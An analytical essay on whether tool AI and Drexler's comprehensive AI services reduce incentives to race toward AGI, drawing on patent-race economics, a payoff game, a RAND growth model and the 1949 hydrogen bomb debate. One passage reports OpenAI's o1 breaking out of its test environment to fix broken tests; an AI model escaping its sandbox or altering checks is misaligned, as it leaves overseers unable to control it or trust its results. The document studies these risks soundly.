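# Do alternatives to AGI weaken the incentive to build it? Evidence from AI development and earlier technology races

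## The question and the incentives behind it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks and can act with little supervision. Several of the largest technology companies say they aim to build it. Many researchers expect it to be followed by superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans in nearly every field. Much of what people hope to get from AGI, such as new medicines and faster science, might also come from AI that stops short of it. That may weaken the incentive to build AGI, or the incentive may stay just as strong because every company and government has to reckon with rivals who might build it anyway.

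### AGI, its alternatives and the models of late 2026

An alternative to AGI is any route to strong problem-solving that stops short of AGI. The simplest is a specialised system, built for one domain, such as predicting the shapes of proteins. Tool AI, which can be much broader, informs or assists people but does not pursue goals on its own. An agent, by contrast, plans and takes many steps towards a goal without anyone approving each one. A collection of bounded AI services, as Eric Drexler proposed, would also count as an alternative.

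In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) distinguishes AGI from its alternatives by defining it as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, each at or above the level of the most capable humans. A system that lacks any one of these is not AGI, such as a Go program, which is highly intelligent but narrow, or a chatbot that waits for instructions, which is general but has little autonomy. On his account, tool AI can be extremely capable as long as it does not combine all three.

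Others define AGI differently. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a Chinese overview of the dispute, lists four incompatible definitions: OpenAI's is based on economic value, researcher François Chollet's on how efficiently a system learns, Google DeepMind's on a profile of cognitive abilities, and Anthropic's on how far AI speeds up research. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* separates generality from level of intelligence. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (systems trained to predict text) were general but barely articulate. Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas argues that if generality is the standard, AGI arrived years ago.

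The leading models of late 2026 are hard to place relative to any of these lines. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on very different tasks. From a single request, the model worked out how to turn an undocumented keyboard into a game console and wrote six games for it. It also picked a research question, found the data and wrote a paper that he rates above what he would expect from second-year doctoral students, though it ran to 182 pages and was not fit to publish. He calls the model "almost" AGI. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but bad at working out what the user wants.

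Whether AGI exists yet is therefore a matter of degree, and "the incentive to build AGI" is in practice the incentive to make AI more autonomous, general and reliable. An alternative to AGI may even be the same model with a person approving each step.

### Why forecasters care

Most forecasts of when AGI will arrive assume that the effort to build it continues. Aguirre writes that expert estimates have fallen within ten years from decades or centuries to single-digit years, with the condition "if we continue our present course". In March 2025 he cited forecasters with good track records who gave a 25% chance of AGI (by some definition) within one to two years and 50% within two to five. Part of his evidence was that companies were on track to multiply the computing power behind their models by orders of magnitude.

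Somebody has to keep deciding to buy that computing power. If specialised systems and tools gave investors and governments most of what they wanted, spending might level off, and a forecast that extrapolates from past spending would predict AGI too early. Tools could also have the opposite effect, since the money they earn can pay for the next general model.

### The two claims

The case that alternatives weaken the incentive to build AGI starts from what people want. Patients want a cure, and don't care whether a general agent or a narrow drug-design system finds it. Aguirre argues that AI tools can deliver the benefits that advocates of AGI promise while people stay in control. Each problem a tool solves would then remove one reason to pay for AGI, which would be expensive and, in his view, a threat to civilisation. The remaining motive is power, but Aguirre argues that AGI would absorb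 power instead of granting it to whoever built it. If he is right about both the tools and the power, a well-informed company or state has little to gain from building AGI.

Someone who expects the race to continue can accept nearly all of this. Even if every developer would prefer a world of good tools to one with AGI, each has to consider that its tools may be worth very little once a competitor has AGI. That makes the situation a race, in which arriving first brings a large gain or arriving late brings a large loss, so each developer speeds up because others might.

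Aguirre himself says that companies see a chance to capture a significant fraction of the world's $100 trillion annual output by automating human labour, and that governments privately think of AGI as a military revolution comparable to nuclear weapons. A tool that assists a worker does not offer a company the same gain, because the company still pays the worker. Having excellent protein models does little to reassure a government that fears a rival will gain a decisive advantage. On this view, the race to build AGI would continue even if the alternatives worked very well.

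The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, criticizes the premise that "if one company doesn’t achieve it, another will" as part of a story that keeps investment flowing and gives governments an excuse not to act. The premise could serve those purposes and still be true, so the criticism does not refute it. But the criticism does matter in one version of the example below, where each side's beliefs about the other determine the outcome.

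### Replacement and pre-emption

Economists have long studied a similar question, whether a firm with a profitable product will develop its replacement. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, defines a firm's incentive to innovate as the difference between what it earns if it invests in research and what it earns if it does not.

In 1962 Kenneth Arrow applied this to a monopolist that nobody can challenge. If its present process earns 40 a year and a new one would earn 100, for example, the innovation is worth 60 to the monopolist, because the new profit replaces the old. A newcomer with no existing profit to lose would gain the full 100. Economists call this the replacement effect. The same reasoning is the economic core of the claim that alternatives weaken the incentive to build AGI. The more a developer already earns from AI tools, the less it would gain from AGI.

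However, this effect depends on a company having existing profits that the new product would replace. Gilbert concludes that competitive firms are likely to have the stronger incentive to innovate when competition in the old product is intense and the new product makes the old one obsolete. If a dozen companies sell similar AI tools at thin margins, none of them has much profit to protect, and a start-up with no tools on sale has none.

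Arrow's monopolist also faces no rival for the new technology. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery dropped that assumption in 1982. In their model, an incumbent and a challenger compete for a patent, and whoever spends more on research is certain to win it. Suppose the incumbent earns 100 if it keeps the market to itself. If the challenger wins the patent, the challenger earns 50 and the incumbent, left with the old technology, earns 20. The challenger will spend up to 50, but the incumbent will spend up to the 80 it stands to lose, so the incumbent wins. It can outbid the challenger because two competing firms together earn less (70) than one monopolist (100). In this pre-emption argument, the threat of a rival restores the motive that the replacement effect had weakened.

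The argument rests on strong assumptions. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that it fails if the winner can transfer the patent, because the more efficient researcher then always wins the race. The objection partly applies to AI companies. They sell access to their models, so a firm that loses the race may be able to buy access to the winner's model, though an army that has fallen behind can hardly count on doing the same.

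Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, made success in research uncertain and found the opposite, that the incumbent invests less than the challenger. Gilbert traces the reversal to Arrow's replacement effect. When the challenger will probably fail, the incumbent stands to gain only the increase over its old profit. When the challenger will probably succeed, both firms have the same amount at stake, provided the invention is "drastic", meaning so much better that the old technology no longer limits what its owner can earn. Overall, the incumbent therefore has less reason to spend. Pre-emption can return if the old technology is a close substitute for the new one, and Gilbert reports that it is easy to construct examples in which the incumbent then invests at more than twice the challenger's rate.

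Igami (2013), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, modeled both the incentive to pre-empt rivals and the reluctance to eat into existing sales, using data on hard disk manufacturers from 1981 to 1998. Incumbents had strong motives to pre-empt newcomers and a substantial cost advantage over them, but still adopted the new technology later. In this draft of the study, that reluctance explains at least 51% of the gap in timing. This is good evidence that a profitable substitute slows the firm that owns it, but weaker evidence that it slows the technology, because the gap exists only where newcomers went ahead.

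How close the competitors are also matters. Gilbert describes models of patent races in which firms compete hardest when their knowledge is similar and a firm far enough behind drops out. In other models, the laggard spends more to catch up. The frontier developers, the companies training the most capable general AI models of their time, are close together. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, a widely used comparison of AI models, passing Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. But according to thezvi, the leaders tie at 62 when Fable runs at a less extreme setting.

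### A worked example

A developer deciding whether to build AGI faces both replacement and pre-emption. An example with invented numbers shows how they combine. Two players each choose to build AGI or hold back. Building costs 50. A player who builds alone gets 100; if both build, each gets 65. A player who holds back relies on a substitute, which is worth more when neither player builds (the value of the alternative) than when the other player has AGI (the value when behind).

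| One player's choice | Payoff if the other holds back | Payoff if the other builds |
|---|---|---|
| Build | 100 − 50 = 50 | 65 − 50 = 15 |
| Hold back; substitute worth 40, or 10 when behind | 40 | 10 |
| Hold back; substitute worth 60, or 10 when behind | 60 | 10 |
| Hold back; substitute worth 60, or 20 when behind | 60 | 20 |

When the substitute is worth 40, a player earns 50 by building and 40 by holding back if the other player holds back, and 15 by building and 10 by holding back if the other player builds. Building is better either way, so both build and each gets 15, though each would have had 40 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Better information would not help, because a player who knew the other was holding back would still build to gain the extra 10. Getting both to hold back would require changing the payoffs, for example through an agreement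 with penalties.

If the substitute is instead worth 60, a player whose rival holds back does worse by 10 if they build, which is the replacement effect. A player whose rival builds still gains 5 by building too, which is the pre-emption motive. Mutual restraint is now stable, since neither player gains by abandoning it alone, but mutual building is also stable. Which outcome the players reach depends on assurance, meaning good grounds to believe that rivals are also holding back. With these numbers, a player does better by holding back if they think the chance that the other will do the same is above one in three. The AI Now Institute's criticism has force here, because telling everyone that the race is inevitable lowers that estimate and can help to bring the race about.

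If the value when behind then rises from 10 to 20, holding back earns 60 rather than the 50 from building if the other player holds back, and 20 rather than 15 if the other player builds. Each player does best by holding back whatever the other does, so neither needs to monitor the other. Raising only the value when behind would achieve less. With a substitute worth 40, or 20 when behind, each player wants to build if the other holds back and to hold back if the other builds, so the likely result is that only one builds.

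The example yields three questions that apply to any technology with a substitute, hydrogen bombs and refrigerants included:

1. How good was the substitute while nobody had the stronger technology?
2. What was the substitute still worth once a rival had the stronger technology?
3. Could rivals see each other holding back?

If the substitute for AGI is good but loses most of its value once a rival pulls ahead, a developer's choice depends on whether it can see that rivals are holding back. If the substitute is poor, seeing a rival hold back only confirms that the developer can take the lead.

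### What the example leaves out

The players in the game know every number in the table. In reality, nobody knows what AGI would yield, what it would cost, or what good tools would be worth alongside it, so two people can agree on the arithmetic and still disagree about whether a race is rational.

There are also only two rivals. With more, any one of them could leave the rest behind by building AGI. If each of eleven rivals independently has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all of them do is about 31%. Formal models of AI races vary the number of players and many other factors.

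The model also leaves out harm that falls on everyone. Suppose AGI brings an expected loss of 20 to both players, whoever builds it, and the substitute is worth its original 40. Building alone now earns 30, so mutual restraint becomes stable. But if one player builds, the other still does better by building too (−5 rather than −10), because it suffers the loss either way. If rivals came to believe Aguirre's warnings, they might escape the prisoner's dilemma, but each would still need assurance that the other would not build.

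The example also treats the substitute and AGI as separate projects. In AI they share chips, researchers and often the same underlying model, so work on tools may make AGI cheaper. In the version most favourable to restraint, the substitute is worth 60, or 20 when behind. If the cost of building falls from 50 to 35, building is again the better choice in both columns, by 65 to 60 and 30 to 20.

Finally, the players care only about their payoffs, which leaves out prestige, curiosity and belief in a mission. A better protein model is no substitute for someone who wants the general machine for its own sake. Musser recalls the researchers who pursued general machine intelligence in the 1990s, a low point for the field, when colleagues considered anyone who talked about real thinking machines a crank. There was little money in it and hardly a race to win. Huxiu reports that Shane Legg, who went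 on to co-found DeepMind, was one of those who later settled on the name AGI. Aguirre notes that DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all began with AGI as their specific goal. In September 2026, Huxiu reports, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the term no longer had any bearing on the company's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a mission-level, even spiritual, concept.

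## Drexler's argument that AI services leave little reason to build AGI

The worked example used invented payoffs, so it cannot show how good a real substitute for AGI might be. Drexler (2019) was very optimistic, arguing in *Reframing Superintelligence* that a large enough collection of AI services could do anything AGI could do. His argument is easier to follow alongside an earlier, simpler proposal by Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities.

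### Karnofsky's tool AI

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, criticised a charity that worked on the dangers of AGI for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. An agent would make the same calculation and then act on the result. Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always separate the calculation from the action, so even a system with the abilities of AGI could run in a "tool mode", with people deciding what to do with its answers.

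Some people had told Karnofsky that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power and outrun other teams. He did not deny this, but replied that anyone who did so would be ignoring ordinary caution out of "shortsighted greed" and would be unlikely to apply a theory of safe AGI either. He thought the remedy was security that stops people from launching unsafe agents. He had offered a safer substitute but no reason to think that the race would become less appealing, and Drexler tried to provide one.

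### The argument step by step

Drexler starts from the premise that people value an AI system for what it does, such as driving a car, proving a theorem or disarming an opponent. He accepts that curiosity and old ambitions will lead some people to want self-directed, human-like machines. But he thinks the stronger drives of military competition, economic competition and the wish to improve human welfare do not in themselves call for such machines. Armies and companies care about how good and reliable a service is, and how much time and money it takes to get it.

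No single service needs every ability. A translation system can be excellent without being able to design a spacecraft. But people keep wanting new things, so the range of services has to keep expanding, which requires a general ability to develop new ones.

Developing a service is itself a series of tasks. Engineers decide what the system should do, design it, train it, test it, release it and improve it with feedback from users. AI can take over more and more of this work, and better AI speeds up the development of better AI. In Drexler's version, this feedback loop runs through a research process made up of many systems, rather than inside a single machine that rewrites itself, as many people had expected. The products are separate from the systems that develop them. The end point, which he calls Comprehensive AI Services, is a range of services that eventually reaches a superintelligent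 level and includes the development of new services.

A comprehensive collection of AI services could provide or develop anything an AGI agent could offer. This is true more or less by definition, since Drexler intends "comprehensive" to cover as much as the "general" in AGI. AGI would only add the combination of these abilities in one self-modifying agent with its own goals, which he considers a drawback. A single opaque agent would make it harder for engineers to test components separately, compare rival designs and use one system to look for faults in another. He also thinks that building such an agent would take conceptual breakthroughs, whereas services can grow out of ordinary engineering. He concludes that the practical incentives for developing AGI agents "appear surprisingly weak".

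Drexler uses medical research as one example. He finds it hard to imagine developers training one generic system to treat "curing cancer" as a single task. Instead, some systems would develop laboratory techniques, others would run experiments or model biological processes (as AlphaFold already does for protein shapes), and others would compare research proposals. People would still allocate the money and approve the trials, as the law already requires, and AI would help them understand how each proposal could affect patients.

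A general or a chief executive might still feel pressure to hand control to a machine that makes better decisions. Drexler agrees that this pressure is real for what he calls tactical decisions, such as guiding missiles or trading shares, where speed is critical. He thinks it is weak for strategic decisions, because an AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a leader who is short of time can pick one. A strategy developed slowly by people can also include very fast responses, as American nuclear strategy does. Drexler expects senior decision makers to keep their authority "unless forcibly dislodged".

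### What Drexler concedes

Drexler considers one kind of AGI unnecessary, a single, opaque, self-modifying agent that pursues goals in the world. On the broader definition of AGI, a complete set of his services would come close to AGI. His argument therefore gives companies and states a reason to avoid one design, but no reason to stop short of superintelligent abilities. They could race for the best services much as they could race for AGI.

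Drexler also thinks AGI, in his own narrow sense, seems likely to arrive "unless actively prevented", because so many people want to build it. Services that can develop any kind of AI can also develop a dangerous agent, so they lower the barriers to building one. This is the case in the worked example where the cost of building falls and restraint fails even though the substitute is good. A weak incentive can be enough when the cost is low and many people have the means. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a later post in which Drexler describes the importance of concerns about agents as "assumed, not debated".

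### Whether agents outperform tools

The independent researcher Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that agents will beat tools at both acting and learning. The essay is mainly a reply to Karnofsky, but if it is right, Drexler's plan for keeping people in charge would also sacrifice performance.

The argument about acting is partly arithmetic. If a person who approves trades accounts for half the time each decision takes, faster software can at most double the firm's trading speed. Removing the person would double the speed at the start, but would make the process eleven times faster once the software is ten times faster. At some point the firm would do better with a somewhat worse AI that acts alone than with a better one that has to wait for approval.

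People can also make decisions worse. In "advanced chess", where players may consult a chess program, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they mostly chose among moves the program suggested. Gwern writes that by about 2007, human mistakes, including mouse slips, increasingly decided games. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

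Drexler himself gives share trading as an example of a tactical decision, so he and Gwern agree about it. Chess is a harder case for him, because humans stopped being useful there through poor judgement as well as slowness. Drexler can answer that chess has an unambiguous goal, whereas the criteria in strategy are often unclear, and a leader who picks from a list of excellent options is partly deciding what to aim for. That seems right for a government choosing between war and compromise. It is less convincing for a company that wants to maximise profit, because that goal is nearly as clear as winning at chess. If a rival did better by letting an AI set prices and choose products, the company's managers would have to justify their own role in those decisions.

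Gwern argues that a system learns faster if it can choose what to learn from. Suppose a program has to find the temperature at which a material fails, to within a thousandth of the possible range. It would need something like a thousand tests at random temperatures, but only ten if it always tests the middle of the remaining range. Gwern finds the same advantage at many levels of machine learning, where programs do better when they can choose which parts of an input to concentrate on, how long to compute, which examples to train on and even how to design the next program. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, learned to play at a professional level by predicting human moves, but it became superhuman by playing against itself.

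Gwern's examples show that choosing actions is useful in training, but not that the finished product has to act without approval. A program that selects its next training example is making a choice, but it is hardly an agent in the sense that worries people, and AlphaGo's self-play produced a Go program. Drexler separates the process that develops a system from the system that people use, and most of the examples belong to development. Gwern's argument is stronger for long tasks in the real world. A system meant to run a laboratory for a month probably has to practise something similar, and that training will produce an agent.

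Large language models complicate both Gwern's and Karnofsky's arguments. The models gained much of their ability by predicting a fixed body of text, the kind of passive learning that Gwern expected to fall behind. But they also learned to imitate people who pursue goals. Gwern remarks that the danger of agent-like behaviour inside a tool seemed mostly theoretical until GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, proved so good at acting like an agent. Karnofsky had assumed that a tool becomes an agent only when a programmer writes the instruction to execute. A user can come close to that with a language model by asking for the next step and having a computer carry out the answer.

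Gwern also offers a short proof that an agent can never do worse than a tool. An agent can always choose just to communicate, which makes it a tool, so given enough data to learn when acting helps, it will match or beat one. The proof covers only performance, but a hospital or a bank also pays for reliability and for having someone to answer for mistakes. Gwern accepts that the law, unusual situations and the fear of very bad outcomes may delay agents or stop people from adopting them, but insists that "the pressure will always be there".

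### The safe interval

Drexler responds to the danger he concedes by arguing that AI services at a superintelligent level will, or readily could, exist before AGI agents do. People could use these services for strategic advice, monitoring and defence, so an AGI agent that appeared later would face opponents with comparable abilities and far greater resources. If this worked, a country without AGI would remain safe after a rival had built it. In the terms of the worked example, the substitute would keep its value for a country that had fallen behind, so countries would have much less reason to fear falling behind.

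But the plan needs services to arrive long enough before AGI for people to build defences. Once services can automate AI research, somebody can use them to develop AGI. An impatient developer might not even need to automate research, and could instead connect a service that writes plans to one that carries them out and give the pair internet access. If that is enough, AGI will arrive at about the same time as the services.

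Drexler expects a delay because he thinks AGI agents require conceptual breakthroughs. Yet services good enough to automate research would presumably make those breakthroughs easier. A better defence is that the improvised pair, with one half planning and the other carrying out the plan, is not what he means by an AGI agent. Each half has a limited job, people can read the plan before it is carried out, and the pair has no lasting goal beyond what somebody asked for. That might well make it safer than an opaque agent, but it would do little to slow a race, because a developer in a hurry can skip reading the plans and would then have general AI that acts without supervision.

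Drexler's account of the incentives is also somewhat hard to reconcile with the idea that the world needs special defences against AGI agents. If these agents would be hardly more capable than the services, nobody gains much by rushing to build one, but the need for special defences is unclear. If they would be much more capable, building one before the defences are ready could bring enormous power, which many people would find a compelling reason to do it. Drexler could reply that an agent with harmful goals may be dangerous without being more capable. That would explain the defences, but his claim that the incentives are weak would still depend on there being no real advantage in putting everything into one system.

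### How far tasks can be split up

Whether such an advantage exists depends on how cleanly work divides into parts. Drexler acknowledges the criticism that developing many differentiated systems could be expensive, but replies that engineers already build broad systems out of narrower ones. A self-driving car that talks to its passengers has separate components for seeing, planning, recognising speech and interpreting meaning. People also divide the design of complicated machines into smaller tasks. He argues that a single agent doing the same work would still have to perform all these subtasks, but they would be hidden from view.

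One objection to this argument comes from machine learning, where training one system on a whole task, from the raw input to the final result, often works better than training the parts separately and joining them. When parts are joined, each passes only some of its information to the next. Drexler treats this "end-to-end" training as a good way to build an individual service, but argues that broad work still contains many distinct tasks, which are best learned separately.

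Companies have less incentive to build AGI if tasks split cleanly, because a company can then prosper by selling one excellent service and lose little business to a rival's general system. But if much of the difficulty lies in carrying an understanding of the whole task from one step to the next, a general system has an advantage that grows with the length of the task, and customers will pay for it. The leading models of 2026 suggest that general systems have an advantage. Specialized systems might have managed the very different jobs that Ethan Mollick gave Claude Fable 5.2, but Anthropic did not have to build one for each job.

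This counts against the idea of many narrow systems more than against Drexler's full position, which allows a service to have broad knowledge of the world as long as its task is limited. One general model that does thousands of separate jobs, each at someone's request, could count as thousands of services.

### What commercial agents have settled

Developers have gone beyond the tools Karnofsky described. In *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, written for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2025) described language models that assist programmers alongside early forms of autonomy, such as AI that runs automated experiments or manages other AI. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book on the dangers of AI, attributes the trend to companies making their systems more agentic because it "makes business sense" and because users want it. Gwern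 had predicted this trend, whereas Karnofsky had argued that tools should be the default picture of how AGI would work.

Drexler's argument holds up better, because his services always included agents with "stable, bounded capabilities". The commercial agents of 2025 and 2026 mostly fit that description. A company trains a model and sells access to it, and the model does not rewrite itself during a job. The user sets the task and judges the result. The success of these products shows that people will pay for autonomy within a task, but it is little evidence of whether they would pay for an agent that chooses its own tasks.

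One of Drexler's reasons for confidence in bounded agents now looks weaker. He argued that strongly optimising a system for a limited task constrains it, because the pressure to be efficient leaves it no resources for anything else. *If Anyone Builds It* recounts how OpenAI's model o1 broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. The model was still pursuing its task, but by a route its developers had not intended, and pressure to perform well does not rule that out.

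The commercial record also suggests that companies could move easily from services to AGI. Drexler himself says there is "no bright line" between them. A customer who trusts an agent with an hour's work will soon want to give it a day's, and each extension can pay for itself. A company could go a long way towards AGI in this way without ever deciding that AGI was worth building.

### The price of stopping at tools

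Several plans of 2025 and 2026 would halt this process and keep AI as a tool. Sytsma's report gives an idea of what might be lost by doing so. He compares a "Tool World", in which AI only ever assists people, with an "Agent World", in which AI can do a person's job alone and firms can run as many copies as their computing power allows. He presents these as extremes rather than forecasts, with the real future likely to fall between them.

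Both worlds start in 2025 with the same economy. Output (*Y*) depends on physical capital such as buildings and machines (*K*), the level of technology (*A*) and labour. The worlds differ in what counts as labour and who can do research:

| | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|
| Output | *Y* = *K*^0.35 × (*A* × *H*)^0.65 | *Y* = *K*^0.35 × (*A* × (*H* + *wN*))^0.65 |
| Research effort | *R* = (1 + *t*) × *S* | *R* = *S* + *aM* |

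*H* is the number of human workers and *S* the number of human researchers. *N* and *M* are the numbers of AI agents in production and research, respectively. In Agent World, each production agent does the work of *w* people, between 1 and 10, and each research agent does the work of *a* people, between 1 and 20. In Tool World, AI raises each human researcher's productivity by a fraction *t*, between 0.1 and 0.9.

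The number of workers in Tool World grows only as fast as the population, by 0.7% a year at first and 0.5% by 2045. In Agent World, firms can add workers by buying computers. If agents doubled the effective workforce, output would rise by about 57% at once, even with no new buildings or technology (2^0.65 is about 1.57). Firms spend part of the extra output on more computers, which run more agents. Computing power gets 15% cheaper each year until it reaches 1% of its 2025 price. In the model, agents can help replicate themselves from some year between 2026 and 2030, so the number that a given amount of hardware supports rises as prices fall.

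Research adds another feedback loop. Technology improves with research effort, but economists have observed in many industries that each advance makes the next one harder to find. Agent World can have millions or even billions of artificial researchers working on these harder problems, while Tool World relies on a slowly growing number of human researchers.

Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times for the years 2025 to 2045, drawing the uncertain numbers from wide ranges each time. Without any AI, the economy grows by 1.8% a year. Growth averages 2.0% in Tool World and 5.8% in Agent World, so the mean gap is 3.8 percentage points, while the median gap is 2.6. By 2045, Agent World's economy is on average about 3.6 times as large.

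That last figure depends heavily on a few extreme runs, in some of which Agent World ends up larger by several orders of magnitude. A better guide to a typical run is the median growth gap, which compounds over twenty years to an economy roughly 1.7 times as large. The outcome depends most on how many agents a unit of computing power can support. Sytsma varies this number by a factor of a thousand and calls it highly speculative.

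Tool World comes out ahead in about 2% of runs, by around 0.1 percentage points a year, when agents are inefficient and computing power is scarce. The reason may be that, in Sytsma's formula, AI boosts human researchers in Tool World but not in Agent World, where a small number of weak agents may not make up for the missing boost.

Surprisingly, growth improves only marginally when agents make up less than a quarter of researchers. When they make up more than 90%, growth by 2045 is far higher than in Tool World, although different parts of the report give advantages ranging from 15 to more than 30 percentage points. If this is right, a country that automates its research halfway has many of the drawbacks of agents without the main benefit, so it has a strong reason to continue automating.

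Sytsma also calculates that, through 2045, the safety of Tool World would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times the economy's 2025 output to make up for the lost output. The lower figure is for a planner who strongly dislikes risk. He considers this a low threshold if the alternative carries a risk of catastrophe. By his formula, even the most risk-tolerant planner he considers should turn down Agent World if it came with roughly a 10% chance of losing all output from the start. However, making agents able to replicate one year earlier is worth about 60% of annual output, which would reward whoever hurried.

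### What the estimate leaves out

Sytsma assumes that developers have solved the problems of safety and control, so his figures show the benefits of agents without the risks that form the main argument against them. He also leaves out unemployment, political resistance and explicit limits on energy. He assumes that agents can replace people perfectly in production, though he notes that studies of existing AI suggest it complements human labour instead. In that case, the number of people would limit Agent World too.

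Sytsma calls the result "unsurprising" because he defines Tool World as an economy held back by human population growth and Agent World as one that is not. After twenty years of AI tools, Tool World's output is only 3% higher than it would have been without AI. Someone who expects tools to transform science will think that far too low, and a higher figure would narrow the gap with Agent World.

Neither Tool World nor Agent World matches Drexler's proposal. His services would automate AI research and include agents that finish tasks on their own, both of which are forbidden in Tool World. The 3.8-point gap is therefore a better estimate of what would be lost under Karnofsky's proposal, in which a person has to act on every answer, than of what would be lost by not building a self-modifying general agent. If Drexler is right about what services can do, they would produce much of the growth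 that Sytsma attributes to Agent World.

A firm's incentive to pay for research can also be smaller or larger than the gain to the whole economy. Suppose an agent is worth 100 to a customer and costs 10 to run. A developer without competitors might charge 80 and keep 70. If several developers sell almost the same agent, competition may push the price down towards 10, and customers keep nearly all of the gain. The incentive can exceed the economy's gain when a developer takes customers from a rival. If a slightly better agent wins customers worth 50, its developer gains 50 while the economy gains very little. With frontier developers as closely matched as they are in 2026, both effects are probably present, and a growth model cannot show which is larger.

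A government has more reason to care about total output, since it can tax it and turn it into military strength. Sytsma observes that a country with agents could grow much faster than one without them, and that this could shift the balance of power. But he models a single advanced economy, with no trade, conflict or spread of technology between countries. His model therefore estimates the economic effect of everyone stopping at tools, but not what a government's tools would be worth if it stopped and another country did not.

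## The hydrogen bomb: building the stronger weapon when fission bombs might have sufficed

In 1949 the United States had to judge how much its fission bombs would be worth if a rival obtained the hydrogen bomb. Because the country already had a weapon that could destroy cities, the hydrogen bomb is a better test of whether a substitute slows a race than the wartime Manhattan Project, which people who call for a state AGI project often take as their model.

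That weapon was the fission bomb, which releases energy by splitting heavy atoms such as uranium. A hydrogen bomb, then called the "Super", uses a fission bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen whose atoms release energy by fusing. American physicists had studied the idea since 1942 without producing a workable design. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first fission bomb, years before most American officials expected it. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, then asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort on the Super.

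### The advisers' alternative

The advisers met in late October under J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. All eight members present opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, though they still supported other nuclear weapons and some fusion research. As alternatives, the General Advisory Committee (1949) proposed that the Commission study how to produce more fissionable material, work harder on atomic weapons for the battlefield, and continue with the "booster", a fission bomb that uses a little fusion fuel to increase its efficiency.

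They thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing that bomb within five years. But the only way to find out whether a design worked was to build and explode it, so the country could not settle the scientific question and stop short of building a bomb. Once a design worked, adding cheap deuterium would make the explosion larger, limited only by the size of bomb anyone could deliver.

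The military gain was smaller than the increase in energy. The radius of blast damage grows roughly with the cube root of the energy, so a bomb with 1,000 times the energy has about 10 times the damage radius and destroys about 100 times the area, which matches the committee's upper estimate. The members could not tell whether the Super would cost less than fission bombs per square mile destroyed.

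Six of them, including Oppenheimer and the chemist James Conant, wrote that the United States should never build it. They argued that using it would mean deciding to kill a vast number of civilians, and that it might become a "weapon of genocide" because its power had no inherent limit. They also feared the radioactivity from even a few explosions. They didn't think American work on the Super would deter the Soviet Union from building one, and they argued that a reprisal with a large stock of atomic bombs would be about as effective as one with the Super.

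In a separate opinion, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the Super "necessarily an evil thing" and wanted the United States to invite other countries to join it in pledging not to build one. They thought that even without inspectors, existing instruments would very probably detect another country's progress once it reached a test.

In the terms of the worked example, the majority thought the United States would do best not to build the Super, whatever the Soviet Union did, because fission bombs would still be useful against a rival that had it. Fermi and Rabi were closer to the version in which restraint depends on assurance that the rival will also hold back, though they too counted on the fission stockpile if the pledge failed.

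### Why Truman went ahead

The Commission split three to two against the Super. *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949) gave President Truman the commissioners' views. It included a calculation that, compared with continued work on fission bombs, Supers might not greatly increase the area the country could destroy in retaliation by 1956. Henry Smyth, one of the three opponents, added that a decision against the Super would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed.

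Gordon Dean, one of the two dissenters, replied that a public renunciation would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly and might shake the confidence of Western European countries that relied on American protection. He wanted to first approach Moscow secretly about international control, and to build the bomb if that failed. The other dissenter, Lewis Strauss, told Truman in his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949) that he believed he had started the debate with a memorandum to his colleagues after the Soviet test.

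The strongest pressure from Congress came from Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired its committee on atomic energy. In a letter to Truman, he accused the Super's opponents of contradicting themselves. He asked how existing bombs could be an adequate answer to the Super if it was so much worse than they were. By his figures, it would take about 143 existing bombs to match one Super that destroyed 1,000 square miles. He warned that catastrophe was "all but certain" if the Soviet Union got the weapon first.

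The contradiction is less serious than McMahon thought. If a weapon can already destroy most of the targets that matter, a far more destructive one may add little military advantage. McMahon himself reported the opponents' point that Moscow covered only about 120 square miles and that few Soviet cities were large enough to need a Super. He answered that a Super could also destroy fleets, groups of air bases and scattered factories, and would not have to land close to its target.

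The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) wrote that it "would be intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the hydrogen bomb if the United States did not. They also wanted the bomb for its own sake, as a possible deterrent and as the most powerful offensive weapon known, so proof of Soviet restraint might not have satisfied them. Their position was close to the prisoner's dilemma in the worked example.

No such proof was available. McMahon dismissed a promise without inspections as a "paper pledge". A country could make tritium, a rare form of hydrogen that designers expected to need, in dozens of small reactors that inspectors would struggle to find. American and British intelligence had also just misjudged the date of the first Soviet bomb by three years.

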